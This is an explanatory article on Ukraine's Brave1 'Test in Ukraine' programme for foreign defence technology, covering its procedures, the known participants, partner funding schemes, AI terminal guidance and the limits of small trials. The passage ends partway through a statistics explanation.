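# Test in Ukraine: Ukraine's programme for testing foreign defence technology in wartime

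## What the programme is and how a company gets a test

Test in Ukraine is a Ukrainian state programme for foreign makers of defence technology. A company brings or sends a product to Ukraine, such as a drone, ground robot, jammer or targeting software. Soldiers with combat experience try it and give the company their verdict and advice on what to change. The Ministry of Digital Transformation (Mintsyfra) launched the programme in July 2025, and Brave1, the state's defence-technology cluster, runs it.

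Weapons testing is unusual work for a digital ministry, but Mintsyfra began coordinating defence innovation after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, according to *Accounting Chamber* (2025), from the army news agency ArmyInform. It helped bring Starlink satellite terminals into the country and started the "Army of Drones", a project that grew into a wider programme for uncrewed systems. Brave1 came out of that work. The government presented it in Kyiv on 26 April 2023, and the Ministry of Economy of Ukraine's *Defense tech to become one of the rapid economic growth drivers* (2023) lists six founders: the ministries of economy, defence, digital transformation and strategic industries, the General Staff, and the National Security and Defence Council. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who has headed Brave1 since the summer of 2025, counts eight.

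Brave1 gives grants to developers, helps them test, and puts them in touch with army units and investors. Its money passes through the Innovation Development Fund, a state body. According to ArmyInform, by the end of 2025 Brave1 had issued more than UAH 2.6 billion in grants and registered nearly 4,900 developments from over 2,350 developers.

Long before Test in Ukraine began, foreign manufacturers could arrange for a particular Ukrainian unit to use their product in service and give feedback. Innovation Agency Lithuania's *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, a guide for Lithuanian firms, still lists this route and recommends it especially for equipment supplied through an aid programme. Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention (NACP) writes in *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism* (2026) that new products of all kinds were reaching combat units in an "unsystematic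 and uncontrolled" way because no proper legal procedure existed. Even so, in April 2025 the deputy defence minister, Valerii Churkin, was already offering partner countries the chance to test their products in Ukraine. Three months later, Brave1 added a single place to apply and a set of steps to follow.

### The launch in Wiesbaden

Ukraine announced the programme at LANDEURO, a two-day conference on land forces that the Association of the United States Army held in Wiesbaden, Germany. According to Whitaker's (2025) report for the US Army, *Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation to LANDEURO audience*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Minister of Digital Transformation, opened his ministry's session by recorded video. His adviser Giorgi Tskhakaia gave the rest of the presentation and told the audience, "Let's test everything in Ukraine."

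Fedorov told companies they would gain experience that no laboratory can reproduce. Artem Moroz, Brave1's head of investor relations, told Reuters that Ukraine would learn which technologies exist, while the programme "gives companies understanding of what is really working on the front line" (*Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons*, FBC News, 2025). He listed air defence among Ukraine's top priorities, including interceptor drones, AI-guided systems and anything that could stop glide bombs, the winged bombs that Russian aircraft release from a distance. Ukraine also wanted uncrewed vessels, and fire control or AI guidance that would make howitzers more accurate.

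Mintsyfra also saw the trials as a way to bring foreign designs into Ukrainian factories. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine launches platform for testing Western weapons* (2025), the ministry told foreign firms that they could team up with Ukrainian manufacturers to scale up production of what they had tested.

Press accounts disagree about when the programme began. Litnarovych, in *Want to Test Your Drone in Combat?*, dates Brave1's announcement to 16 July 2025, which is also Whitaker's date for the video. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine invites foreign defense companies to test weapons on the battlefield* and Desmarais, in *Foreign defense companies can now test weapons in Ukraine*, date it to Thursday 17 July. The conference lasted two days and Ukrainian officials kept posting about it, which would explain the one-day difference. DSEI Gateway's *'Test in Ukraine' initiative attracts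 45 international companies* (2025) gives 1 August, but this is almost certainly a mistake, since that was the day Hrytseniuk gave the first count of applicants, at an event in Lviv. Developers could already apply on 17 July, as Hubina (2025) reported that morning in *Ukrainian defence-tech cluster Brave1 presents platform for testing foreign technologies*.

### From application to report

Suppose a foreign firm wants to test an interceptor drone, a small aircraft that destroys other drones in flight. The firm must have a working prototype or a finished product. The drone must also fall within Brave1's interests, which cover almost anything an arms maker might bring. Brave1 says it has ten priority areas. DSEI Gateway's account of them lists thirteen items, so Brave1 must group some together. The items are aerial drones, ground robots, counter-drone systems, naval drones, AI and machine learning,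 electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or intercepting radio and navigation signals, and defending against this), signals intelligence, ammunition, lasers, communications, navigation, missiles and propulsion.

Both companies and governments may submit products. Officials at the launch spoke of "partner" and "allied" countries without defining either term. Projects with grants from Brave International, Ukraine's joint funding scheme with partner states, must go through the programme, according to the Russian-language news report *Украина запускает новые правила для разработки оружия с партнерами*.

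The firm applies online. A Brave1 spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that applicants must supply their prices, good photographs and video, clear technical specifications, and a description of the product's advantages. The request for prices suggests that Brave1 is considering what the army could afford as well as whether the product works. The list does not include safety certificates or a weapons review, the legal check that international law requires for new weapons.

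Brave1 then makes an initial assessment of whether the product suits the programme. If it does, the two sides agree on the format and conditions of the trial. Innovation Agency Lithuania lists these steps in order but does not give Brave1's criteria or say how long each step takes.

The firm can choose between two formats. In an on-site test, which Brave1 markets as "Test Together", the company's own engineers come to Ukraine and take part, so they can change a setting or swap an antenna between flights. In a delegated test, or "Leave it to us", the company ships the product, trains the Ukrainian team online and waits for a written report. Its staff avoid a trip to a country under missile attack, but the company has to rely on other people's account of what went wrong. Sources differ on which format they call "independent testing". Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global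 Military Innovation*, a government announcement, uses the term for the on-site format, where the company acts for itself, while RBC-Ukraine uses it for the delegated one, where Brave1 acts without the company.

Next the drone has to cross the border. Drones and other military technology need a permit from the State Service for Export Control, which also controls imports, according to The Kyiv Independent's summary of a Brave1 manual. Non-military goods come in under the general customs rules. The summary does not mention dual-use goods, meaning civilian products with military uses, but the Ukrainian law on military transfers covers them too, so a maker of radios or thermal cameras would do well to ask about them. Approval under that law can take up to 90 days once the authorities have the application and supporting papers, according to the US International Trade Administration's *Ukraine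 Country Commercial Guide*.

Mezha reported from Lviv that Hrytseniuk promised "you don't have to wait months for testing permits" in Ukraine. That can be true even if an import permit takes up to 90 days, because the two permits are separate. But a firm has to allow time for both in its schedule, and three months is a long time for a type of drone that may be out of date within a season.

Brave1 promises to give the company a structured report after the trial, with an analysis of performance and comments from the soldiers who used the product. Desmarais adds that the report will suggest changes. An on-site team hears much of this in person. Brave1 also offers to introduce the company to a Ukrainian manufacturer working on similar technology, so the two can make the product together and get it to the troops sooner. Brave1 did not promise at the launch to buy anything.

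If the drone is damaged in the test, the company can ship it home or donate it to Ukraine, according to The Kyiv Independent's summary of the manual. The choice matters much more for a sensor or radio whose design the maker wants to protect than for a cheap drone. The summary does not cover wreckage that nobody can recover.

### Proving ground or front line

The trial takes place either on a proving ground or at the front. A proving ground is a military range that soldiers have set up to resemble combat. They may jam a drone's radio link and send it after realistic targets, but no enemy is present, and they can stop, adjust and repeat the test. A good result shows that the product works under the difficulties the testers thought of. In a front-line test, Ukrainian troops use the product against Russian forces and report back to the maker. Only this kind of test shows how the product performs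 against an enemy who is trying to defeat it, but nobody controls the conditions. A drone may fail because of a design fault, a tired pilot or a new Russian jammer, and the unit may never learn which.

Official wording does not clearly separate testing in combat from testing in conditions that resemble it. Digital State UA's announcement first offers companies an evaluation "under real-world combat conditions". It then places the first trial, by the German manufacturer Diehl, on the training ground of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade, in surroundings "closely resembling combat", and a few lines later calls this "a live operational context". Litnarovych, writing for the state-backed outlet United24 Media, describes testing in "Ukrainian combat zones" in one paragraph and at test ranges in "near-combat conditions" in the next. dev.ua's *Brave1 has launched a platform that will enable international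 companies to test* also refers first to a "real battlefield" and then to a training ground close to combat.

Much of the foreign press reported the stronger version. Reuters wrote about arms companies testing "on the front line", and Desmarais wrote about prototypes going to "the battlefield".

Who attends a test determines whether it is on-site or delegated, while its location and the presence of an enemy determine whether it is a proving-ground or front-line test. The Defense Post's *Ukraine Turns Frontlines Into Testbed for Foreign Military Tech* treats these as a single choice, in which a company either tests on the front lines or delegates the job to Brave1. Nothing in Brave1's own description supports this. A company's engineers may spend an entire on-site test at a range, and a delegated product could in principle go to a unit in combat.

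The most specific statements suggest that tests usually take place at a proving ground. According to Mintsyfra's text, as relayed by RBC-Ukraine, companies test at a training ground "with conditions as close to combat as possible", alongside units that have fought. Hubina quotes Brave1 to the same effect. There is less evidence of front-line tests. The platform offers companies "data from the front line", and the import manual, as summarised by The Kyiv Independent, covers equipment lost in battlefield trials. Phrases such as "testing by frontline personnel" don't show where a test took place, because soldiers from the front can try a drone on a range far behind it. Unless a source names a place or an operation, it is safer to read "tested in Ukraine" as meaning a proving-ground test.

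Companies that only want a proving ground can instead apply to Iron Range (Zaliznyi Polihon), the Ukrainian armed forces' own range-testing service. Tests are free, follow an agreed method and end in an official expert conclusion. Foreign makers are eligible, subject to extra security and logistics checks, and can return with an improved version. Iron Range provides a more formal document than Test in Ukraine but less contact with possible partners.

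### Terms that are not public

The price of a test through Test in Ukraine is not public. When Reuters asked Moroz at the launch what companies would pay, if anything, he declined to discuss it, and he was equally reluctant to explain how the scheme would work. The Lithuanian agency says Iron Range is free but gives no figure for Brave1's programme. Even if Brave1 charges no fee, somebody has to pay for shipping, insurance, ammunition, the range and the soldiers' time.

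The data from a test includes flight logs, video, records of jamming and the soldiers' comments. The maker needs it to improve the product. Ukraine could use it to improve a rival product from one of its own companies, or may want to keep it from Russia. Digital State UA says that participants get guidance on "data protection", which leaves open who owns the results, whether the company may publish them or show them to customers, and whether Brave1 may share them with Ukrainian developers.

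An introduction to a Ukrainian manufacturer can help a company but also put its intellectual property at risk, because the best-qualified partner is often also a competitor. Innovation Agency Lithuania warns firms that test directly with army units to secure their intellectual property, follow the rules on technology transfer and protect their data. The data they collect may also count as a state secret, according to the agency. It often recommends a local presence, such as a Ukrainian subsidiary, and refers companies to a law firm in Kyiv. These warnings are for firms that deal directly with units, but a company in Brave1's programme also has intellectual property and data to protect. It presumably does so by contract, but no model contract is public.

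The published terms also do not cover liability. If a prototype injures a Ukrainian soldier or falls on a house, there are arguments for holding the company, Brave1 or the army unit responsible, and for excusing each of them.

Brave1 has not said publicly who decides whether a product moves from the range into combat. A government resolution of April 2026 gives a partial answer for Ukrainian procurement in general. According to NACP, the resolution lets the Ministry of Defence buy innovative products through a simplified procedure, after which units of the armed forces test them in combat and decide whether they work. Only products that have proved themselves in combat can go on to regular supply, so a good proving-ground report cannot by itself lead to large orders for a foreign company. NACP's account does not mention Test in Ukraine, and it leaves unclear whether the same procedure would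 cover a foreign prototype that the ministry has not bought.

### From one ministry towards another

That resolution is part of a wider shift of defence innovation away from Mintsyfra, which began when Fedorov became Minister of Defence in January 2026. In an interview with dev.ua the following week, *We've made a huge leap. But there's still room to jump*, Hrytseniuk expected no institutional change for Brave1, which had several founders and a supervisory board with independent members. Mintsyfra still held the money at that point, and its budget for the year assigned about UAH 4.99 billion to the capital of the Innovation Development Fund (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, 2026).

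The expectation lasted about two months. On 5 March 2026 the Ministry of Defence wrote to Mintsyfra asking to take over the whole fund, and on 24 March Mintsyfra agreed. These dates come from *Доповнення до інформаційного повідомлення*, a follow-up notice from Рахункова палата (the Accounting Chamber, Ukraine's state audit body). After the fund's transfer, Mintsyfra was to draft amendments to both ministries' statutes, moving its powers over defence innovation to the Ministry of Defence. The notice, which covers correspondence up to mid-May, lists that work as started, with a deadline of 1 July.

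Public statements from those months are consistent with a transfer that everyone had accepted but that was still incomplete. In May, dev.ua's *We are ready to transfer to them everything related to defense innovations* quoted the acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, while the cluster formally remained with his ministry. Around the end of June, Hrytseniuk told a reporter for dev.ua's *Sooner or later it will happen* that the move was logical and certain to come but not a priority, and that it changed "only a budget line". The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Battle Proven 2026*, a call for start-ups with a deadline of 15 June, already described Brave1 as a cluster "supported by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine".

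Then the government changed, and in July the new prime minister's candidate for Mintsyfra was Oksana Ferchuk, a former deputy defence minister (Черненко, 2026, *Федоров*). In the article's headline, Fedorov called it important to watch what became of Mintsyfra and Brave1. Bornyakov left the ministry and later became chair of Brave1's supervisory board, according to dev.ua's *Oleksandr Bornyakov headed the Supervisory Board of the Brave1 cluster*.

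A foreign applicant may notice little of this, because it still deals with Brave1. Hrytseniuk is probably right about the short term. Over a longer period the change could matter beyond the budget, because the Ministry of Defence is also the customer, so the people who run the trials would answer to the people who place the orders. Meanwhile, Ukraine has kept advertising the programme abroad. In November 2026 its delegation presented Test in Ukraine to allies at the NATO Edge conference, according to *Успішно перетворювати технології на військові спроможності* (2026) in the government newspaper Урядовий кур'єр.

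## Which companies and countries have taken part, and what the tests showed

Hrytseniuk told a panel at IRON DEMO 2025, a defence technology show in Lviv, that 45 foreign companies had applied to take part within about two weeks of the launch. DSEI Gateway dates the panel to 1 August, while *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms to Trial Drones* (Kohanets, 2025) dates it to 11 August.

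Most of the applicants made aerial drones, ground robots, or communications and navigation equipment. According to Kohanets, the rest included makers of electronic warfare equipment, laser weapons, missiles, surface drones, AI systems and counter-drone equipment. A Brave1 spokesperson told DSEI Gateway that companies from Australia, North America, Taiwan and the United Kingdom had come forward, but Brave1 did not name them. The spokesperson was probably giving examples, because the list leaves out Germany, and a German company had already carried out the programme's first test.

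Business Insider's *Western arms makers are lining up to test their weapons* (2026), published on 27 May, gave the next figures. By then hundreds of companies had applied. Hrytseniuk said that dozens were testing in Ukraine, some of them on the battlefield, and that the number was growing. These approximate figures appear to be the latest from a Ukrainian official.

Dividing the dozens by the hundreds does not give an acceptance rate, because the dozens are only the companies that were testing in one particular month. They exclude companies that had already finished and those that had permission but had not started. Brave1 has not published how many companies it has turned down, how many have received permits or how many have completed a test. Hrytseniuk did not say how many of the dozens were at the front and how many were on a range.

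Only a few participants are known by name, usually because Brave1 or the company announced a test. Companies have little reason to publicise a failed test, and Brave1 sends its written report to the company. The publicly known results are therefore probably better than those of the programme as a whole.

### Diehl's ground robot

Diehl Defence, the German maker of the IRIS-T air defence system, was the first company to take part. On 28 July 2025, eleven days after applications opened, Fedorov announced that the company had tested a ground robot on a proving ground at the training centre of Ukraine's Third Assault Brigade.

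Officials did not name the model. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military news site, identified it as the Ziesel, according to UNITED24 Media's *German Defense Giant DIEHL Becomes First Foreign Firm to Test Military Robotics*. The Ziesel mainly carries supplies and evacuates wounded soldiers, and Diehl was already showing it in that role in 2020.

Soldiers who had worked with ground robots gave Diehl's team feedback and what Mintsyfra called "clear recommendations for adapting the development to the real front" (Hubina, 2025, *IRIS-T manufacturer tests ground robot in Ukraine*). This suggests that the soldiers did not think the robot was ready for the front as it stood. Neither the ministry nor Diehl published the recommendations, so outsiders cannot tell how much the soldiers wanted changed.

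Eleven days is very little time to apply, get a robot across the border and run a trial, so Diehl had probably arranged much of this before the public launch. It also had good contacts in Kyiv. Rustem Umerov, a former defence minister, had earlier announced a memorandum with the company on tripling supplies of missiles and air defence systems. An unknown start-up is unlikely to reach the range as fast.

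The Ziesel has kept changing since then. Diehl Defence's *UGV Ziesel with PLATON autonomy kit impresses at Enforce Tac* presents the vehicle with hardware and software for driving itself off-road, and says that several armed forces, including Ukraine's, are testing it. Diehl later fired Spike LR guided missiles from an improved Ziesel, the first time the vehicle had carried a guided missile. Ukraine was still evaluating the vehicle at that point, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Diehl Defence conducts successful Spike LR missile firings from Ziesel*. Some of the improvements may have come from soldiers of the Third Assault Brigade, but Diehl has not publicly said so.

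### Start-ups on the range and at the front

In May 2026 Brave1 announced a test by Fiducial Defense, a Dutch company that makes an automatic targeting system for drones. The system uses computer vision, software that recognises objects in a camera image. Fiducial fitted it to the Vovkulaka, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, and spent a weekend testing it with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Brave1 reported "high efficiency in detecting, tracking and automatically intercepting aerial targets", according to UNITED24 Media's *Dutch Company FIDUCIAL Defense Tests AI Drone Target Acquisition System in Ukraine*.

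That is good news for Fiducial, but it is hard to judge because Brave1 did not disclose the hit rate, the number of flights, the type of target or whether the testers jammed the drone. Brave1 also did not name the location, so this is best read as a proving-ground test.

The combination of a foreign targeting system and a Ukrainian drone may matter more than Brave1's verdict. Occam Industries, a British maker of AI software for drones, ended up with the same combination after the European-made drones it had brought proved unsuitable for the front. Two companies are a small sample, but a small foreign firm with good software may find it easier to use a Ukrainian airframe than to develop its own.

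A month after Fiducial's test, the American start-up Surtr tested a system for detecting FPV drones, which pilots fly using the view from an onboard camera. Surtr's software, ParallaxOS, combines data from several kinds of sensor, tracks the objects they detect and uses AI to classify the threats. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *US startup's FPV drone detection system is tested in Ukraine* (2026), Ukrainian soldiers and Brave1 have given the developers feedback that will help them adapt the system "for real combat use".

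Other foreign companies have tested with Ukrainian forces without any stated link to Test in Ukraine. One is Alpine Eagle, a German start-up. In its Sentinel system, an aircraft with a radar detects and identifies an enemy drone, then sends an interceptor to destroy it. Rozouvan reports in *Germany's Alpine Eagle tested Sentinel C-UAS in Ukraine* that on 31 July 2025 the company's commercial director, Michael Golden, confirmed "operational trials" with the Ukrainian armed forces. Test in Ukraine had opened two weeks earlier, so Alpine Eagle may well have made its arrangements directly with the armed forces.

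Alpine Eagle says the system proved effective and that the Ukrainians invited the company back, but it gives no figures. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Alpine Eagle completes successful trials of its air-to-air counter-drone system*, the company cites operational security for withholding its detailed plans. The word "operational" could mean that Sentinel met Russian drones, but the company does not say so.

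The best-known dispute over a foreign product concerns the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. In early 2026 several Western outlets reported technical problems during test deployments the year before. According to DW, the newspaper Die Welt found that many of the drones were not ready to fly or crashed shortly after take-off, and that few hit their targets. It quoted Ukrainian soldiers fighting in eastern Ukraine. Helsing rejected the reports. In late January a spokesperson told DW that Ukrainian soldiers were testing the HX-2 at the front with Helsing's staff, and that the first results were "encouraging".

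Both accounts could be partly right, since a drone can fail often in its first months and improve later. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without the number of launches and hits. The HX-2 is still a useful comparison for Test in Ukraine's announcements, because the bad news about it came out through soldiers who talked to journalists. For Diehl, Fiducial and Surtr, the public record consists almost entirely of what Brave1, the ministry and the companies chose to release.

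### Airbus and Brave Prime

Airbus is the best-known company linked to the programme. Its Defence and Space division signed a memorandum of understanding with Brave1, which Airbus (2026) announced from Kyiv on 1 July. It was Brave1's first strategic partnership with a large Western defence company and the first step in a new initiative, Brave Prime. Iryna Zabolotna, Brave1's chief operating officer, said that Brave1 was moving on from launching start-ups to "forging global industrial alliances".

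Airbus and Brave1 plan to set up joint working groups, with projects ranging from early scientific research to modernising equipment already in use. Airbus will also bring its technologies into Test in Ukraine. The announcements go further than anything the ministry said about Diehl. Airbus speaks of "intensive live frontline co-testing", and Brave1, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні* (2026), also says the joint tests will take place directly on the front line, with soldiers helping to assess the results. Airbus's developers would then use the performance data to make changes.

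The memorandum is evidence of a plan, but the announcements contain no test results. They also leave out which products Airbus will send, which units will use them and when. Most Airbus products, which range from satellites to transport aircraft, seem unsuited to testing at the front. Bird of Prey, which Airbus presents as a defence against one-way attack drones, is a likelier candidate, but that is a guess.

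Airbus also became a partner of Defence Tech Valley, Brave1's annual summit in Lviv, so the deal gives Airbus a way to meet Ukrainian companies as well as a place to test. The 2025 summit drew 5,000 participants and about $100 million in investment, according to UNITED24 Media.

### How partner governments joined

Some governments only refer their companies to the programme. The US International Trade Administration mentions it in its guide for American exporters, and Innovation Agency Lithuania lists it first among its recommended testing routes. Other governments have agreed to pay for joint projects.

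In June 2026 the Ukrainian government approved a single set of rules for these joint schemes, under the name Brave International. The rules cover UNITE-Brave NATO, Brave Norway, Brave France, Brave Germany and Brave Lithuania, as well as any later schemes of the same kind. Yuliia Svyrydenko, then prime minister, put the budget of the first programmes and support instruments at more than €100 million.

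Andrii Muravskyi reports in Ekonomichna Pravda that Ukraine and the partner country will pay equal shares into a joint grant fund and will have equal representation on the supervisory board and on the expert commissions that assess applications. Ukrainian and foreign companies can both apply, and every project must be tested in Ukraine on the Test in Ukraine platform. Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International* gives the same account of the funding and adds that the scheme's aims include finding new products for the Ukrainian forces and raising more money for Ukrainian start-ups.

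The testing rule could make future participation figures hard to compare with the 45 of August 2025 unless they are broken down. Most of the early applicants were presumably foreign companies that wanted a test. Under Brave International, companies will also test because their grants require it, and some of those companies will be Ukrainian. It is unclear from Svyrydenko's summary of the rule whether a test on a range is enough.

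The most detail is available on the NATO scheme, which Ukraine and NATO announced in November 2025. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs the first contest, and Brave1 coordinates on the Ukrainian side. According to NCIA (2026), the first round is worth €10 million, split equally between NATO and Ukraine, and later rounds could bring the funding up to €50 million. The subjects are counter-drone systems, stronger air defence and secure communications at the front.

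Companies register on a website that helps them find partners, then submit joint proposals. The contest accepts only technologies that already exist as tested prototypes. NATO pays for the allied companies from its assistance package for Ukraine, while Mintsyfra pays for the Ukrainian ones. Companies from NATO countries must check their eligibility with their national delegation. When NCIA described the contest in April, it did not mention a compulsory test in Ukraine. The government approved that rule almost three months later.

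The Norwegian scheme is worth €20 million, according to Delo.ua. Even if the full €50 million for NATO counts towards Svyrydenko's total, the two schemes add up to only €70 million, so at least €30 million must come from the other countries or from another kind of support. Her announcement did not include separate budgets for France, Germany and Lithuania.

Germany's part began when Fedorov and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, signed a letter of intent. Fedorov said joint grants would go to Ukrainian and German companies working on uncrewed systems, AI, high-power lasers, communications and missile technology. In France, Brave1's partner is the Defence Innovation Agency, a state body.

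The European Union runs a similar scheme with Brave1, called BraveTech EU, but holds the tests outside Ukraine. The European Defence Agency (2026) has €35 million for the second phase, which runs until the end of 2028. It plans a test campaign in Portugal, where the companies can operate their systems alongside participants in the EU's military trials. The four most advanced technologies will go on to further trials in 2027. Soldiers from Ukraine and EU member states contribute their expertise. This may be the more practical choice for a company that cannot get insurance or an export licence for Ukraine, although its drones would not face real enemy attempts to shoot them down.

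### The complaint that Western companies are too slow

Companies that get to Ukraine may still struggle to keep up with the pace of development there. Oleksii Vyskub, Ukraine's first deputy defence minister, told Business Insider that Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months and send them back into combat. Many Western firms make changes only after long testing and review. Most of them, he said, are slow to develop a drone at all. He could think of only one Western company ready to work at the Ukrainian pace, and he did not name it.

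At that pace, a Ukrainian drone would have gone through three updates between Diehl's trial in July 2025 and Vyskub's interview ten months later. A company that spends those ten months refining its design may return with one that counters a Russian jammer no longer in use. Vyskub recommends that Western firms keep full-time representatives in Ukraine, as Kohanets also reports in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*. These representatives can see what soldiers need and how fast those needs change.

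Arsen Zhumadilov, who runs the Defence Ministry's procurement agency, told Janes, a defence publisher, that opening an office does not make a company "present in Ukraine". He said it should next build the capacity to maintain and repair its products there, and then form partnerships with local companies. *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe* also reports the view of Elliott Murphy of ADS, a British defence industry association, that firms feel they have to turn up because somebody will sooner or later ask whether Ukraine uses their technology and, if not, why not. He thought a maker of nuclear submarines might be an exception. This pressure may partly explain the limited presence that Zhumadilov complains about, since a company can satisfy a customer who asks with one test and a small office.

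The main accounts of Vyskub's remarks include no direct reply from companies. Occam told Business Insider that testing with Brave1 let it "quickly move from what doesn't work to what does". Alpine Eagle has said that it gets insights in Ukraine in weeks rather than months. Both comments describe how fast a company learns and don't address Vyskub's point about how fast it ships a better drone.

Skycutter, a small British company with front-line experience in Ukraine, is a stronger counterexample. It won the first Gauntlet, an American contest for attack drones that began in February 2026, with an overall score of 99.3, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026). Axios does not link the company to Test in Ukraine, but Skycutter's win shows that a Western firm can build a competitive drone when it works closely with Ukrainians, which is more or less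 what Vyskub recommends.

His complaint is still an impression, because he gave no list of companies and no development times, and he was speaking only about drones. Three months is a sensible interval for changing a radio or software on a cheap drone that will probably not survive many flights. It is much less sensible for a missile or a vehicle that carries wounded people, where a hasty change can kill the user. Large Western manufacturers also sell to armies at peace, which tend to want a fixed design with years of spare parts.

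Some of the delay may also come from Ukraine's import permits, which can take as long as a full Ukrainian update cycle. A full-time representative in Kyiv would not shorten that wait, but a Ukrainian partner that builds the drone locally might.

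## How AI systems are tested and trained on battlefield data

Software is quicker to change than an airframe, so AI suits foreign companies that have to keep up with Ukrainian development. Most of the AI under test performs narrow tasks, such as finding an object in a camera image, following it as it moves, or holding a course when satellite navigation fails. At the front, Ukrainian forces also use AI to process intelligence and control automated firing positions, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Ground robots are beginning to use AI too. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) reported in early December that the 429th Achilles brigade and the company Tencore had tried an AI navigation system for ground robots during a combat mission at the front.

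### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, usually to a target an operator has selected. An ordinary FPV drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. This link is often weakest just before impact, when the drone is low, far from the pilot and perhaps near a jammer protecting the target. A sudden turn by the target also makes manual control much harder at this stage, as the Czech news site První zprávy notes in *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026).

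With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone towards the target, picks the target out on the screen and hands over control. Software on the drone then tracks the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the course. This needs no radio link, so jamming the link no longer protects the target.

The operator in this case decides what to attack and when to hand over control, while the software works out where the target is and how to reach it. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, describes another common use, in which a drone enters an area the operator has assigned, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The operator chooses the area and the mission, but the software picks out the particular vehicle or soldier. The ministry maintains that a human makes the decision to strike, which is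 plainly true when the operator has selected the target. When the drone searches an area, the human decides earlier and knows less about what the drone will find. Many of the legal and moral objections to autonomous weapons concern this second use.

### Occam Industries

Gui Wainwright, a British engineer, began contacting Ukrainian brigades while on paternity leave and offering to build AI for them, according to Atanasova (2026) in *Occam Industries*. He went on to co-found Occam, whose software runs on a drone's own computer and flies parts of a mission without satellite navigation or a radio link. Occam makes no drones itself and wants to fit the software to ones that other companies already mass-produce.

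Occam tested the software through Test in Ukraine in January 2026. The software worked in early tests, according to Business Insider, but the European-made equipment carrying it did not suit conditions at the front, so Brave1 put Occam in touch with Ukrainian drone makers.

Brave1 cleared Occam's technology only as fit for testing on Ukrainian platforms, according to *Occam raises €3M to advance autonomous drone systems* (Biggs, 2026). Occam could then go on to another test, this time on a Ukrainian drone adapted to bad weather and the strain of combat. The clearance does not establish how often the software hits its target.

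The January tests probably took place on a proving ground, although ITKeyMedia's *Tech Horizons Leads EUR 3M Investment Into UK's Occam Industries* calls them "battlefield evaluations". Four months later, Business Insider still described Occam's software and its new Ukrainian drones as "headed to the battlefield". Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Drone Autonomy Developer Occam Raises €3.8 Million* (2026) reported that by the end of September, Wainwright was saying that several Ukrainian manufacturers and brigades were deploying and testing the technology. Atanasova's article in November refers to technology "deployed in combat". Occam seems to have moved from proving-ground tests to front-line use in less than a year, but it has not published a hit rate or named the brigades.

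The test had commercial value long before then. Occam announced Brave1's assessment in February together with €3 million of investment, and the company had raised €7 million in total by the end of September.

Accounts differ on how much control the operator keeps. Biggs reports that Occam wants "bounded autonomy", with decisions left to the military chain of command. According to ITKeyMedia, the software can run on a drone with its radio removed, and if left unsupervised it will keep attacking threats until none remain or the drone can no longer act. Wainwright told the outlet that pilots are responsible for releasing the software in a suitable place against suitable targets, and that future versions will have guardrails. The two accounts are consistent only if the decision to release the drone counts as the decision to strike, since a drone without a radio cannot be called back.

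ITKeyMedia also describes such a drone as effectively immune to spoofing, the use of false signals to mislead it. This is fair for radio signals, but a decoy or smokescreen could still defeat the camera.

### The September 2026 trial

Occam's case involves only one company, and no scores were published. The Ministry of Defence and Brave1 released more detail about a trial of terminal guidance against moving ground targets, which they announced on 8 September 2026. Центр журналистских расследований (the Centre for Journalist Investigations) reported on the trial the same day in *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением*.

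Seven companies tested drones under the same scenario. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. The software therefore had to fly at least the last 500 metres by itself. The companies used multirotor drones in a size class above 10 inches that could carry at least two kilograms. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass.

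Six of the seven companies passed, and the ministry and Brave1 recommended their products for procurement. The fixed scenario shows that this was a proving-ground test. The ministry called it the first large-scale test of the technology with a single scenario and clear criteria. The number of companies was large, but the test involved at most 21 flights.

The common scenario is more useful than announcements such as Brave1's praise for Fiducial, because a buyer can compare companies that faced the same task. But the ministry did not say whether anyone jammed the drones, which is a serious omission because the technology is mainly meant to beat jamming. It also did not give the weather, the time of day or the vehicle's speed. It is unclear how much the pilot helped find the vehicle before letting go of the controls.

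The ministry did not name the seven companies or give their nationalities, so it is unknown whether any were foreign. It had identified all eight manufacturers in an earlier trial as Ukrainian (*Brave1 tests a new type of FPV drones in field trials*). The seven could all have been Ukrainian too, since more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026). The ministry also did not present the trial as part of Test in Ukraine, so it is best treated as a separate procurement test that Brave1 helped to run.

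Alongside the results, the ministry announced that successful AI-guided strikes in combat had increased tenfold since the start of the year. The figure counts hits but not misses and has no starting number, so the increase could come entirely from Ukraine using many more of these drones.

### What a small trial can show

Suppose a company flies its drone at a target 20 times and hits it 14 times, a hit rate of 70% (these numbers are invented). The drone's true hit rate, meaning its rate over a very large number of flights in the same conditions, could be quite different, because luck can strongly affect the result of only 20 flights.

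A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval, which statisticians calculate as follows:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

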